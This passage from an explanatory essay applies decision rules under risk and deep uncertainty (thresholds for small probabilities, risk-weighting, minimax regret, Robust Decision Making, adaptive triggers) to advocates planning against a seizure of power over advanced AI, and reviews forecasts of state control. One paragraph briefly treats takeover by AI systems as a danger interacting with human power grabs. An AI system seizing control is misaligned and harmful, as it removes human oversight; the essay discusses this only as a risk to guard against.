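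Kosonen raises several objections that apply wherever the threshold is set. No threshold excludes all the objectionable bets and keeps all the reasonable ones, because a bet just above it seems no better than one just below. Which possibilities fall below the threshold also depends on how finely people describe them. With enough detail, every possible future does, leaving nothing to plan for. Grouping outcomes by how good they are avoids this problem, as does ignoring the best and worst few per cent of each option's results.

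These repairs leave another problem. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1% and owns a ticket that will have a 1.5% chance of winning a large prize if a coin toss makes it valid. Before the toss, the overall chance is 0.75%, so the owner will sell the ticket for a penny. If the toss makes the ticket valid, the same person will pay a substantial sum to buy it back. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads to verdicts much like the fanatic's or makes preferences circular.

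Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a more modest proposal that needs no fixed cut-off. It defends rounding very small probabilities to zero on the grounds that the evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite figure. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, yet the difference changes an expected value a thousandfold. This is a good reason to distrust calculations about Pascal's mugging. It is less of a reason to disregard a 5% estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of two or three but is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

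### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Some people would refuse the tail programme simply because it will probably achieve nothing. Expected value doesn't account for this kind of caution, but the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility does, by adding a function r that turns each probability into a weight. The calculation starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each successive improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which reduces the weight of unlikely improvements.

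The company programme does at least 1 unit of good in every future. It has a 30% chance of doing at least 4 more units, and a 25% chance of doing another 5 beyond those. Its score is 1 + 4 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.25² = 1.67. The tail programme scores 0.33. The broad programme, which always does at least 3 units, scores highest at 3.10.

This calculation applies the six people's caution to their own achievements. As altruists, they should probably be cautious about how the future turns out instead. Suppose a seizure is the worst of the three futures, state control is the best, and six people's work is too small to change this order. The chance of avoiding the worst future is 95%. Squaring it gives about 90%, which leaves almost 10% of the weight for a seizure instead of 5%. The company-led future gets 41% and the state-led one 49%. Multiplying the original table by these weights puts the tail programme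 far ahead, with 6.68.

| Programme | Expected value | Seizure ignored | Cautious about own achievements | Cautious about the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Company | 3.45 | 3.20 | 1.67 | 5.10 |
| Tail | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6.68 |
| Broad | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.71 |

Scores can be compared only within a column. Two advocates may therefore be equally averse to risk even if one calls the tail programme too risky and the other calls it necessary insurance. They may disagree only about which risk matters.

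Buchak's theory doesn't prevent Pascal's mugging, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. Squaring a probability of one in 10 quadrillion gives one in 10³², but the mugger can still win by promising more than 10³² happy days. To avoid that result, a theory needs an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, or a function that gives some small probabilities no weight.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues against risk aversion altogether. Good and bad luck tend to even out over a long series of decisions, so all but the most risk-averse people, considering such a series, would prefer to maximize expected value each time. A foundation that funds a hundred projects, each with an independent 5% chance of mattering, has a 99.4% chance that at least one will matter. But a hundred groups preparing for the same seizure of power don't spread the risk this way, because if the seizure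 never comes, none of them will have been needed. And when the odds are as long as the mugger's, no realistic number of attempts would make a success likely.

### The chance of making a difference

Advocates often prepare for scenarios with probabilities between 1% and 10%, which are ordinary risks. People buy insurance against much smaller ones. But the chance that one group's work changes what happens is far smaller. Kosonen considers a donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety, which lowers the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10 billion. If the effect grows in proportion to spending, and six people working for three years cost $3 million, their work would lower the probability by about 1 in 33 million. That is thousands of times smaller than Buffon's threshold for taking a probability seriously, but it is well above Monton's threshold and above one in a billion, the lowest probability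 at which Tarsney's argument works.

The group's entry of 60 could stand for a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 600,000 units of good if someone attempts a seizure. Combined with the 5% chance of an attempt, the chance of making a difference is 1 in 200,000, which Condorcet would have ignored. The other programmes may also be unlikely to make a difference, because most attempts to change a law or a company's policy fail, and many of those that succeed would have succeeded anyway. A threshold for the chance of making a difference could therefore remove large parts of every column and leave mainly small, dependable benefits, such as having trained a few people.

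If everyone ignored small probabilities, the results could be terrible. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 10,000 independent systems, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If every operator ignores chances below 1 in 1,000, nobody fires. The operators could avoid this by considering their combined chance of success, but then each operator's decision depends on how many others are in the same position, even if they are far away and never communicate.

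The same reasoning explains why few people think it fanatical to vote. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, compares work on large risks to voting in an election, where one ballot is very unlikely to decide the result. A voter knows roughly how elections work and how many people take part, so the small probability is a share of a large, well-understood one. The six can make a similar claim if they can explain how a field of several hundred people could plausibly make a seizure less likely, and then estimate their share of that effect.

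Without such a route, advocates are closer to the mugger's victim. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour sets the mugging in a quiet pub, where a stranger asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. Buying the drink could help in some unforeseeable way, but so could refusing, and nobody has evidence that either is more likely to help. Evidence that advocates' work is more likely to help than harm matters more than their exact chance of affecting the future.

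### Losses without a clear limit

The philosophers' examples give the size of the prize, but climate economists don't know how bad the worst outcome could be, and the probability of a loss may fall only slowly as the loss gets larger. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme results quickly become so improbable that they can hardly affect the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly. For example, under a power law, doubling the size of an event always divides its probability by about the same number.

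In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) made a rough guess of a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C. A bell curve centred on 3°C with the same 5% chance of exceeding 10°C would put the chance of exceeding 20°C at about 1 in 30,000. A fat tail like Weitzman's can arise even if the true distribution is a bell curve, because people with little data don't know how wide the curve is, and averaging over all the possible widths produces a fat tail.

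Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with the fact that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. Suppose each halving of society's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, a common assumption in economics. The table compares two invented distributions with the same chance of losing half of all consumption.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Fat-tailed probability | Contribution | Thin-tailed probability | Contribution |
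|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 9% | 0.36 | 9% | 0.36 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 3% | 0.48 | 1% | 0.16 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1% | 0.64 | 0.04% | 0.02 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 0.33% | 0.85 | 0.0005% | 0.001 |
| 1/32 | 1,024 | 0.11% | 1.14 | 0.000002% | 0.00002 |

The contributions add up to the expected value, across all these disasters, of one more unit of consumption. In the thin-tailed case, the total soon settles at about 0.55. In the fat-tailed case, each row is a third as likely as the one above it but matters four times as much, so the contributions keep growing. The total passes 18 after ten rows and 300 after twenty, and it has no limit. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has now to secure slightly more consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend this, but he concluded that the results of cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on assumptions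 about extreme outcomes that nobody has observed.

Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough relative to how quickly extra consumption becomes more valuable as consumption falls, that value has to rise without limit, and consumption has to be able to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Changing any one of these conditions in the example makes the total finite. The total is 1.8 if each further halving of consumption is a fifth as likely as the one before instead of a third, 0.54 if each halving makes an extra unit only twice as valuable, and about 3.5 if consumption can't fall below 1/32 of today's level.

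Nordhaus also objected that, under the assumption of unlimited value, society would pay any price to remove even a negligible chance of zero consumption. This is Pascal's mugging with a disaster in place of the reward. In his modelling, a climate catastrophe occurred only if the climate was highly sensitive to greenhouse gases, damage rose steeply and governments failed to respond. He expected people to learn as temperatures rose and to change course.

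Weitzman's warning about averages also applies to the six advocates. Their entry of 60 combines every possible seizure of power. Suppose nine in ten seizures would be brief and reversible, and one in ten would be permanent. If the tail programme would do 12 units of good in a brief seizure and 492 in a permanent one, the average is still 60, but 82% of it comes from permanent seizures, which have a probability of only 0.5%. Ignoring probabilities below 1% would cut the programme's total score from 3.50 to 1.04. The group should therefore spend more effort on how lasting a seizure could be than on what a typical one would look like. There is also less basis here for Nordhaus's hope that people will correct mistakes as they go, because a regime that nobody can overrule might leave no opportunity to do so.

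The infinite result doesn't help the group, because it concerns the value of a guaranteed unit of consumption in the worst futures, and six people can't guarantee anything. Raising the stakes also raises the value of every programme that helps in a seizure, so if the stakes were infinite, all three programmes would tie. If the stakes in that column were 1,000 times larger, the tail programme would score about 3,000, the broad programme 303 and the company programme 253. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on the group's guesses about its own influence during a seizure, which is what it knows least about.

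### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when disasters and the costs of averting them are large, it can be a mistake to avert every disaster that would be worth averting on its own. In one of their illustrations, averting two catastrophes would permanently cost 20% and 10% of consumption, respectively. Suppose the first is a pandemic and the second a nuclear attack, and that society would pay up to 25% to avert the pandemic alone and up to 12% to avert the attack alone. Each project then passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

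In Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits of averting several catastrophes add up while the costs multiply. Let w be the most that society would pay to avert one catastrophe alone, and t the actual cost, both as shares of consumption. With the same assumption about the value of consumption as in Weitzman's example, define B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − t) − 1. Averting both catastrophes is then as good as multiplying consumption by:

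(1 + B₁ + B₂) ÷ [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂)]

Averting only the pandemic is as good as a permanent 6.7% rise in consumption (1.333 ÷ 1.25). Averting only the attack is as good as a 2.3% rise, and averting both is as good as a 5.8% rise. Society should therefore avert the pandemic and accept the risk of the attack. After paying to prevent the pandemic, it has less to spare, and the future it is protecting is richer, so extra consumption matters less.

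This reasoning applies to governments deciding how much of national income to spend on safety. Six people's budget is too small to make anyone noticeably poorer, and when costs and benefits are all small, assessing each project separately gives nearly the right answer. Their projects can still interact in another way, because a takeover by AI systems would cancel the benefit of preventing a seizure. An independent 20% chance of such a takeover lowers the value of cutting the chance of a seizure by one percentage point from 0.8 to 0.64.

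Reducing one such danger makes it more valuable to reduce the other, which is the opposite of Martin and Pindyck's result. If each danger has a 20% chance, the future has a 64% chance of surviving both. Halving either danger alone adds 8 percentage points, and halving both adds 17, one more than the sum of the separate gains. That extra point is a small reason for advocates to favour safeguards that work against both dangers, such as rules that stop any single person or AI system from controlling a company's most powerful models.

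## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

The tail programme has the higher expected value only if the chance of a seizure of power is at least 4.9%, and the group's estimate of 5% is little better than a guess. Under deep uncertainty, people either don't know the probabilities of the scenarios or can't agree on them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale of uncertainty. The first level is ordinary statistical uncertainty, such as an oil company faces when it has records of thousands of wells. At the next level, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. At the third, they have little basis even for listing the outcomes.

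The arrival of AGI is far below the oil wells on this scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, point out that nobody can judge forecasters by their record on AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts of who will control AGI have the same problem.

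### Rules that use no probabilities

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule now called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst result is best. The worst results in the group's table are 0 for the government and tail programmes, 1 for the company programme and 3 for the broad programme, so under this rule the group should choose the broad programme.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores likelihood. The broad programme does worst in the state-led future, but it still does at least 3 units of good there. Maximin would require the group to choose it for that reason even if that future had a one-in-a-million chance, and even though the company programme does far more good under company control and the tail programme does far more in a seizure. Maximin also depends on which futures are listed. If the group adds one in which AI progress stalls and none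 of its work matters, every programme has a worst result of 0 and they all tie.

As with risk aversion, the answer changes if the six worry about how the future turns out instead of what they themselves achieve. The worst result is then a seizure of power, whichever programme they choose, and under maximin they would choose the tail programme.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by regret, the gap between what an option yields in a scenario and what the best option for that scenario would have yielded. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

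| Programme | Regret if state-led | Regret if company-led | Regret if seizure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0 | 9 | 60 | 60 |
| Company | 3 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Tail | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Broad | 1 | 6 | 54 | 54 |

The tail programme wins by a wide margin, although it achieves nothing in the future the group thinks most likely. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods in climate economics, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. In the group's table, switching from maximin to minimax regret changes the choice from the safest programme to the riskiest.

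Minimax regret does not need the doubtful 5%, but it gives more weight to the equally doubtful 60. The tail programme has the lowest maximum regret as long as its entry for a seizure is above 14, whereas under expected value it needed about 59. Someone who follows this rule would also pay Pascal's mugger. Once the scenarios include one in which he keeps his promise, refusing him carries an enormous regret, and the tiny probability of that scenario makes no difference.

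Regret also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the group finds that it can't hire anyone to run the tail programme and removes it from the list. The best available result in a seizure is then 6, and the largest regrets become 9 for the government programme, 3 for the company programme and 6 for the broad programme. The company programme now beats the broad one. When the tail programme was listed, the broad programme was ahead, with a largest regret of 54 against 55. The order of these two programmes shouldn't depend on an option that the group can't carry out.

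Mogensen and Thorstad have a further objection to using regret. If an unpreventable runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, there would be no regret in Savage's sense, but it would still be a catastrophe. The developers of RAND's method for deep uncertainty defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Ministers may well want this, but that isn't a strong reason for altruists to choose the same way.

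Satisficing means setting a level that counts as good enough and looking for an option that reaches it. The choice depends on the level. If the group wants at least 3 units of good in every future, only the broad programme reaches it. At 4 units, no programme reaches the level in every future, and the company and broad programmes each reach it in two. At 5, the company programme reaches it in two futures and the broad programme in one. Above 10, only the tail programme reaches it in any future.

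If returns don't diminish, dividing the budget helps a little under the first two rules. Giving a quarter to the government programme and the rest to the broad programme raises the worst result from 3 to 3.25. Giving 87% to the tail programme and 13% to the company programme cuts the largest regret from 8 to about 7.

### Using a range of probabilities

The six know something about the probabilities. They might agree that the chance of a seizure is between 1% and 10%, keep the chance of company control at 25%, and give state control the rest. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the theory of a rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility, which applies Wald's idea to expected values. An advocate using it calculates each option's expected value under every set of probabilities the range allows, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

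The government programme has its worst result when the chance of a seizure is 10%, and the other three have theirs when it is 1%. The table shows the results alongside those of the other rules.

| Measure | Government | Company | Tail | Broad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Broad |
| Largest regret | 60 | 55 | 8 | 54 | Tail |
| Number of futures with at least 3 units | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Broad |
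| Lowest expected value | 2.85 | 3.29 | 1.10 | 3.28 | Company |

The company programme wins by 0.01. If the six accept that the chance of company control could be 24% rather than 25%, the company programme's lowest expected value falls to 3.20 and the broad programme leads with 3.27. The result also depends only on the ends of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives the most extreme opinions too much influence, because a programme gets no credit for doing well under all the moderate ones.

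In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) define a robust strategy differently, as one that gives up a little expected performance for a much better result in the worst cases. The broad programme is robust by that standard, because its expected value is only 0.10 lower than the tail programme's and its worst result is 3 rather than 0.

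Three of the four programmes are therefore robust by at least one reasonable definition. Advice to choose a robust strategy means little until someone specifies which futures it has to withstand and what counts as doing well in them. The government programme doesn't come first under any of these rules, although someone planning only for the most likely future would choose it.

### Robust Decision Making

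Real policy problems may have thousands of possible futures and no obvious list of options. Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, or RDM, for such problems around 2000. Analysts propose a strategy, simulate it in many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again.

*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains exploratory modelling, which RDM depends on. As the computer scientist Steven Bankes described it in 1993, exploratory modelling starts from the assumption that many models are plausible. Analysts run all of them to find out which conclusions change and why. In ordinary modelling, analysts assemble what they know into one credible model and use it as a stand-in for the real system. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that RDM aims to improve decisions, not predictions.

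Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the procedure with a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-saving technology. It went roughly as follows:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many different consumers of energy choose technologies, and their choices affect the economy and each other's later decisions.
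2. They picked three strategies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to limit each uncertain quantity to a plausible range. The possible combinations were still far too numerous, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 of them to stand for the rest.
4. They identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and calculated each strategy's regret in every resulting scenario.
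5. They searched the full range of possibilities for cases that contradicted their findings. Analysts who find such cases can use them to design a better strategy and start again.

The combined policy could beat the tax alone if consumers wanted different things and the technologies either became more productive as more people used them or had to be tried before people could judge them. A government official can investigate whether those conditions hold, which is easier than predicting the economy for a century.

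The six can do a crude version by hand. Suppose they propose the company programme and count it as a failure whenever its expected value is below 3. They vary the chance of company control from 10% to 40% and the chance of a seizure from 1% to 10%. The programme fails when the chance of company control is below about 22% if a seizure is very unlikely, or below about 18% if a seizure has a 10% chance. The result therefore depends much more on the chance of company control, which the group had hardly questioned, than on the chance of a seizure, which it had argued about. Moving half the money to the broad programme lowers the two thresholds to about 19% and 13%. If the original estimates were right, this change reduces the expected value only slightly, from 3.45 to 3.43.

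A full RDM study takes far more work. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the effort of exploring many futures as the method's main drawback, alongside the advantage that it needs no probabilities as inputs. There is also little evidence that RDM leads to better outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive its tools, because the long-term results of the decisions are not yet known.

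### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares these approaches using a simple computer simulation. A village on a clear lake wants economic development, which brings pollution. If pollution passes an unknown threshold, the lake will suddenly turn cloudy, perhaps for good. Lempert and Collins tested three ways of choosing a pollution limit: maximizing expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and seeking a robust strategy. They tried three versions of robustness. One gives up some of the best possible performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, another requires acceptable results in a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open.

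ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilds the model and shows why the threshold matters so much. Each year the lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus and receives a natural inflow that averages 0.1, plus the village's pollution, L. If L stays constant, the concentration settles at about:

(0.1 + L) ÷ 0.8

The threshold is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. The village can add up to 0.62 a year before the average concentration reaches the threshold if it is 0.9, but only 0.14 if it is 0.3. Once the lake turns cloudy, it recycles another 0.25 of phosphorus each year. If the threshold is 0.3, even ending all pollution would then leave the concentration at (0.1 + 0.25) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.44, which is above the threshold, so the lake would stay cloudy.

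The village's scientists have studied nearby lakes, and their best estimate of the threshold is about 0.8. The strategy that maximizes expected utility on that estimate starts with pollution at 0.31 and lets it rise by up to 0.027 a year, with a modest safety margin. The village learns about the threshold as it goes, but too late if the threshold is really 0.3. A very cautious strategy starts at 0.01, lets pollution rise by at most 0.01 a year and keeps a safety margin twice as large.

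In the exercise, the cautious strategy has a regret of about 8 if the threshold is 0.9, because the village gives up some development. The strategy based on the best estimate has a regret of about 293 if the threshold is 0.3. If the village weights these regrets by its confidence in its scientists, the two strategies tie when the odds that the scientists are right are 293 to 8, or about 37 to 1. At 95% confidence the odds are only 19 to 1, so the village should still choose caution.

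These figures come from the course, whose instructor couldn't reproduce all of the original results and had to estimate the cautious strategy from a graph. Lempert and Collins themselves found that all three versions of robustness led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from. They also thought the robust approaches captured the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. In the lake model of a later paper, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, the strategy that maximized expected utility performed much worse once its assumptions were in doubt.

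Climate policy has a similar asymmetry. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined published assumptions into 100 models of the climate and the economy, found the best policy for each model, and tested each policy in all 100. On average, emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The policy that maximizes expected welfare, treating the models as equally likely, gets there nearly thirty years later.

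In the lake model, the different versions of robustness lead to the same choice because polluting less prevents the disaster and gives up little if the disaster was never going to happen. None of the group's programmes combines these advantages. The broad programme guarantees a modest result in every future but does little in a seizure, and the tail programme does a great deal in a seizure but nothing under state control. If the six could design a broad programme that did 55 units of good in a seizure, it would rank first under all four rules in the table above. Looking for such a programme may be a better use of their time than arguing about which rule to use.

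### Hidden probabilities

Some critics suspect that robust methods still use probabilities implicitly. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to simulate, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

Counting the futures in which a programme passes a cut-off requires more assumptions. With a cut-off of 4 units, the company and broad programmes each pass in two of the group's three futures, and the government programme passes in one. If the group divides the state-led future into regulation, soft nationalization and a government-led project, the government programme passes in three of five futures, while the company and broad programmes still pass in two. The count treats every future as equally likely, so dividing one into three triples its weight. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because adding a copy of a future with the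 same results changes neither the worst result nor the largest regret.

The same problem arises when the group counts probabilities instead of futures. Martin Starr's domain criterion, an ancestor of RDM's idea of robustness, is to choose the option that is best over the largest part of the range. The tail programme is best whenever the chance of a seizure is above 4.9%, which covers 57% of the range from 1% to 10%. But giving every figure in that range equal weight amounts to using the average, 5.5%. The group could have used that average to calculate the expected values directly, which are 3.80 for the tail programme and 3.47 for the company programme. Savage made the general objection that uncertainty about which probability is right reduces to a single probability if that uncertainty is itself expressed in probabilities.

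Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the objection assumes one figure in the range is correct and the group doesn't know which. On another view, thin evidence doesn't support any exact figure, and the right response is the whole range. The share of the range that favours a programme then doesn't measure how likely that programme is to be best. They are unsure how many people this reply will persuade, partly because supporters of RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. The reply also fails when the group counts futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

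Mogensen and Thorstad do find a use for counting probabilities within the range. They compare Starr's criterion to an election in which each probability counts as one vote for the option that is best at that probability. Similar options can split the vote in such an election. If the group listed two versions of the tail programme, each best over half of the range where the original was best, each would get about 28% of the vote and the company programme would win with 43%. Satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. With a fixed cut-off of 3 units of expected value, the company and broad programmes are acceptable across the whole range, the tail programme across 65% of it and the government programme across 58%. Listing a second version of the tail programme would not change these figures.

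A more practical answer is to bring probabilities in openly at the end. Robalino and Lempert tested their strategies first, then mapped which probabilities would favour each one. The group's 4.9% break-even point is a small example. Nobody has to know the chance of a seizure, only judge whether it is above or below 4.9%, and people who disagree can see exactly what they disagree about.

### Plans with preset triggers

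The rules so far assume that the group chooses once and sticks to its choice for three years. With an adaptive plan, the group takes a first step and decides in advance which events would lead it to change the plan. Planners call the things they watch "signposts", and they call the level or event that sets off a change a "trigger".

Suppose the six spend the first year's money on the broad programme and keep the other two-thirds in reserve. Their trigger is a government taking a controlling share in a leading AI company. If that happens by the end of the year, they will spend the reserve on the government programme, and otherwise on the tail programme. Assume that the trigger occurs in half of all state-led futures and in no others, which gives it a 35% chance, and that late money does as much good as early money. Using the original probabilities, the plan's expected value is:

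- First year: 3.40 ÷ 3 = 1.13
- Reserve: ⅔ × (0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 60) = 3.27

The total is 4.40, compared with 3.50 for starting the tail programme at once. If the group spent a year on the broad programme and then switched to the tail programme whatever happened, it would score 3.47. Waiting lowers the score by only 0.03, and being able to respond to the trigger adds 0.93. The advantage shrinks if the government programme can achieve less after the government has taken control, and disappears if the programme can then achieve almost nothing.

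Choosing the response in advance is hard because some seizures of power might also begin with a government taking a controlling share, if the officials who acquire it then use it for their own ends. If more than about 47% of seizures begin this way, the group should respond to the trigger with the tail programme, because the few cases that lead to a seizure are then worth more in expectation than the many that don't. At 47%, both are worth about 1.4 (0.05 × 0.47 × 60 and 0.35 × 4).

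The trigger also needs an exact definition. A 5% stake, such as the one OpenAI reportedly offered, shouldn't count, but a small shareholding with a veto over new models probably should. A government can gain control through orders and contracts without buying shares, so the group needs a second trigger, perhaps a rule that companies must get permission for every major release.

Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed example. If China besieged Taiwan, a think tank might have two days to approach particular officials in US intelligence, with one policy ready for an incoming Democratic government and another for a Republican one. It would need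 to have built those relationships already. The proposal also identifies the main weakness of triggers, which is that if everyone involved keeps their plans secret, a trigger may not occur until it is already time to act. A government taking shares in a company will probably make the news, but a small group preparing to seize power will try to stay hidden, so the six can't rely on a trigger to know when to start the tail programme.

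### Keeping options open

The reserve in the group's plan is valuable because the six can still spend it in more than one way. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed measuring this flexibility as the share of acceptable long-term plans that remain possible after the first decision. If the six can think of ten acceptable plans, hiring specialist lobbyists scores 0.4 if it leaves four possible, and training generalists scores 0.8 if it leaves eight. The measure gives every acceptable plan the same weight, so it too contains a hidden assumption about probabilities.

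Several recent proposals for AI policy rely on flexibility. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI now but build the capacity to regulate it competently later. Their recommendations include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the ability to test models before release. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on companies. Their case depends on timing, because new institutions take years to build and a government that waits until the risks are obvious may have no time left to build them.

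Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options as possible. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and to scale up their response, and that rules respond quickly to changing conditions. In January 2026 members of Congress and security experts discussed what the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) called "no-regrets" actions on AGI. Literally, a no-regrets action is one that turns out best in every scenario. None of the group's programmes meets that standard, and few real policies would. In ordinary use the phrase seems to mean something closer to satisficing.

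These proposals share RDM's goals, but they don't test a strategy in thousands of simulated futures to find where it fails. The LessWrong proposal's author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the field's most underused tools. The claim that such policies work in a wide range of futures therefore rests more on argument than on tests.

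A test might show that some options are dangerous to keep open. Flexible legal powers over AI companies would help a responsible government in a crisis, but officials planning to seize power could use them too. In the group's terms, such a policy might add 2 units of benefit in the state-led future and lose 30 in a seizure. At the original probabilities, the expected harm (0.05 × 30 = 1.5) would slightly exceed the expected benefit (0.70 × 2 = 1.4). Whistleblower protection carries much less of this risk because it would hardly help anyone trying to take over a company and could help expose them.

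## Forecasts of state control over advanced AI

The six advocates gave state control a 70% chance at the start and have hardly examined that figure since, although their choice of programme depends on it. If the chance of a seizure of power stays at 5% and the remaining probability goes to company control, the government programme has the highest expected value when state control is at least 79% likely. The tail programme has the highest between about 69% and 79%, and the company programme does below that. The group's 70% estimate is just above the lower threshold.

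Published forecasts of state control over advanced AI range from 13% to 79%, mostly because forecasters answered different questions. Some considered whether the US government would run the project that builds advanced AI, and others whether it would take over an AI company for any reason. The highest figure comes from a prediction market in which two fairly modest kinds of federal oversight would be enough for a "yes" resolution.

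### How often the US government controlled earlier inventions

Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, collected 27.5 cases of important innovation from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. Each technology resembles AGI in that it has many uses across the economy, was the goal of a serious scientific field, or can serve both civilian and military purposes. In a later count, the US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 cases, or 28%, where control means that it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. The counts include fractions because some technologies had several developers.

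The rate was 35% during wars and the Cold War, compared with 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects that would cost more than a billion dollars at the scale of today's economy, compared with 24% for cheaper ones. Advanced AI is expensive, so the expensive cases may be a better guide, but counting each of them three times raises the overall rate only to 31%. The rate did not clearly decline over the decades, even though the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme have no obvious successor.

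The differences between these groups may be due to chance. The percentages imply about 15 cases from wartime or the Cold War and 12 from peacetime, and samples that small would often produce a 16-point gap even if the underlying rates were the same. The overall rate is also uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 11% to 45% even if the cases were a random sample and every label were correct.

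Readers also disputed the labels. One pointed out that the airplane and the decoding of the human genome were both labelled as free of US government control, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government in the Second World War, and the government initiated, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. Relabelling those two cases would raise the rate from 28% to 35%. The defence of the airplane label was that the Wright brothers had no ties to the government when they invented the airplane. The critic replied that, by that logic, governments won't control AI either, because McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt invented neural networks with little government involvement.

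The critic's argument is stronger for the purposes of the six advocates, who want to know who will make the decisions once AI is powerful. That may be long after the invention a historian would pick out. In military aviation, for example, the government got involved late but then mattered a great deal. A count based on first inventions probably understates how often governments end up in control.

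### The 2025 workshop

A historical rate leaves out everything specific to AI. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) tried to account for these specifics in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* by convening six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy online for three hours. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

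The participants had to assume that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States develops "AIR-10", a system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They then estimated the probability that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first such system. To count as leading the project, the government must decide whether and when development starts and stops, and end up with a copy of the model that it can deploy as it sees fit.

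This definition excludes a lot. If the White House received a daily report on a company's training run and could halt it, but never did, and the company released the model itself, that wouldn't count, because the government would never acquire the model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any finished model with military uses wouldn't count either, because the government would have had no say in the model's training.

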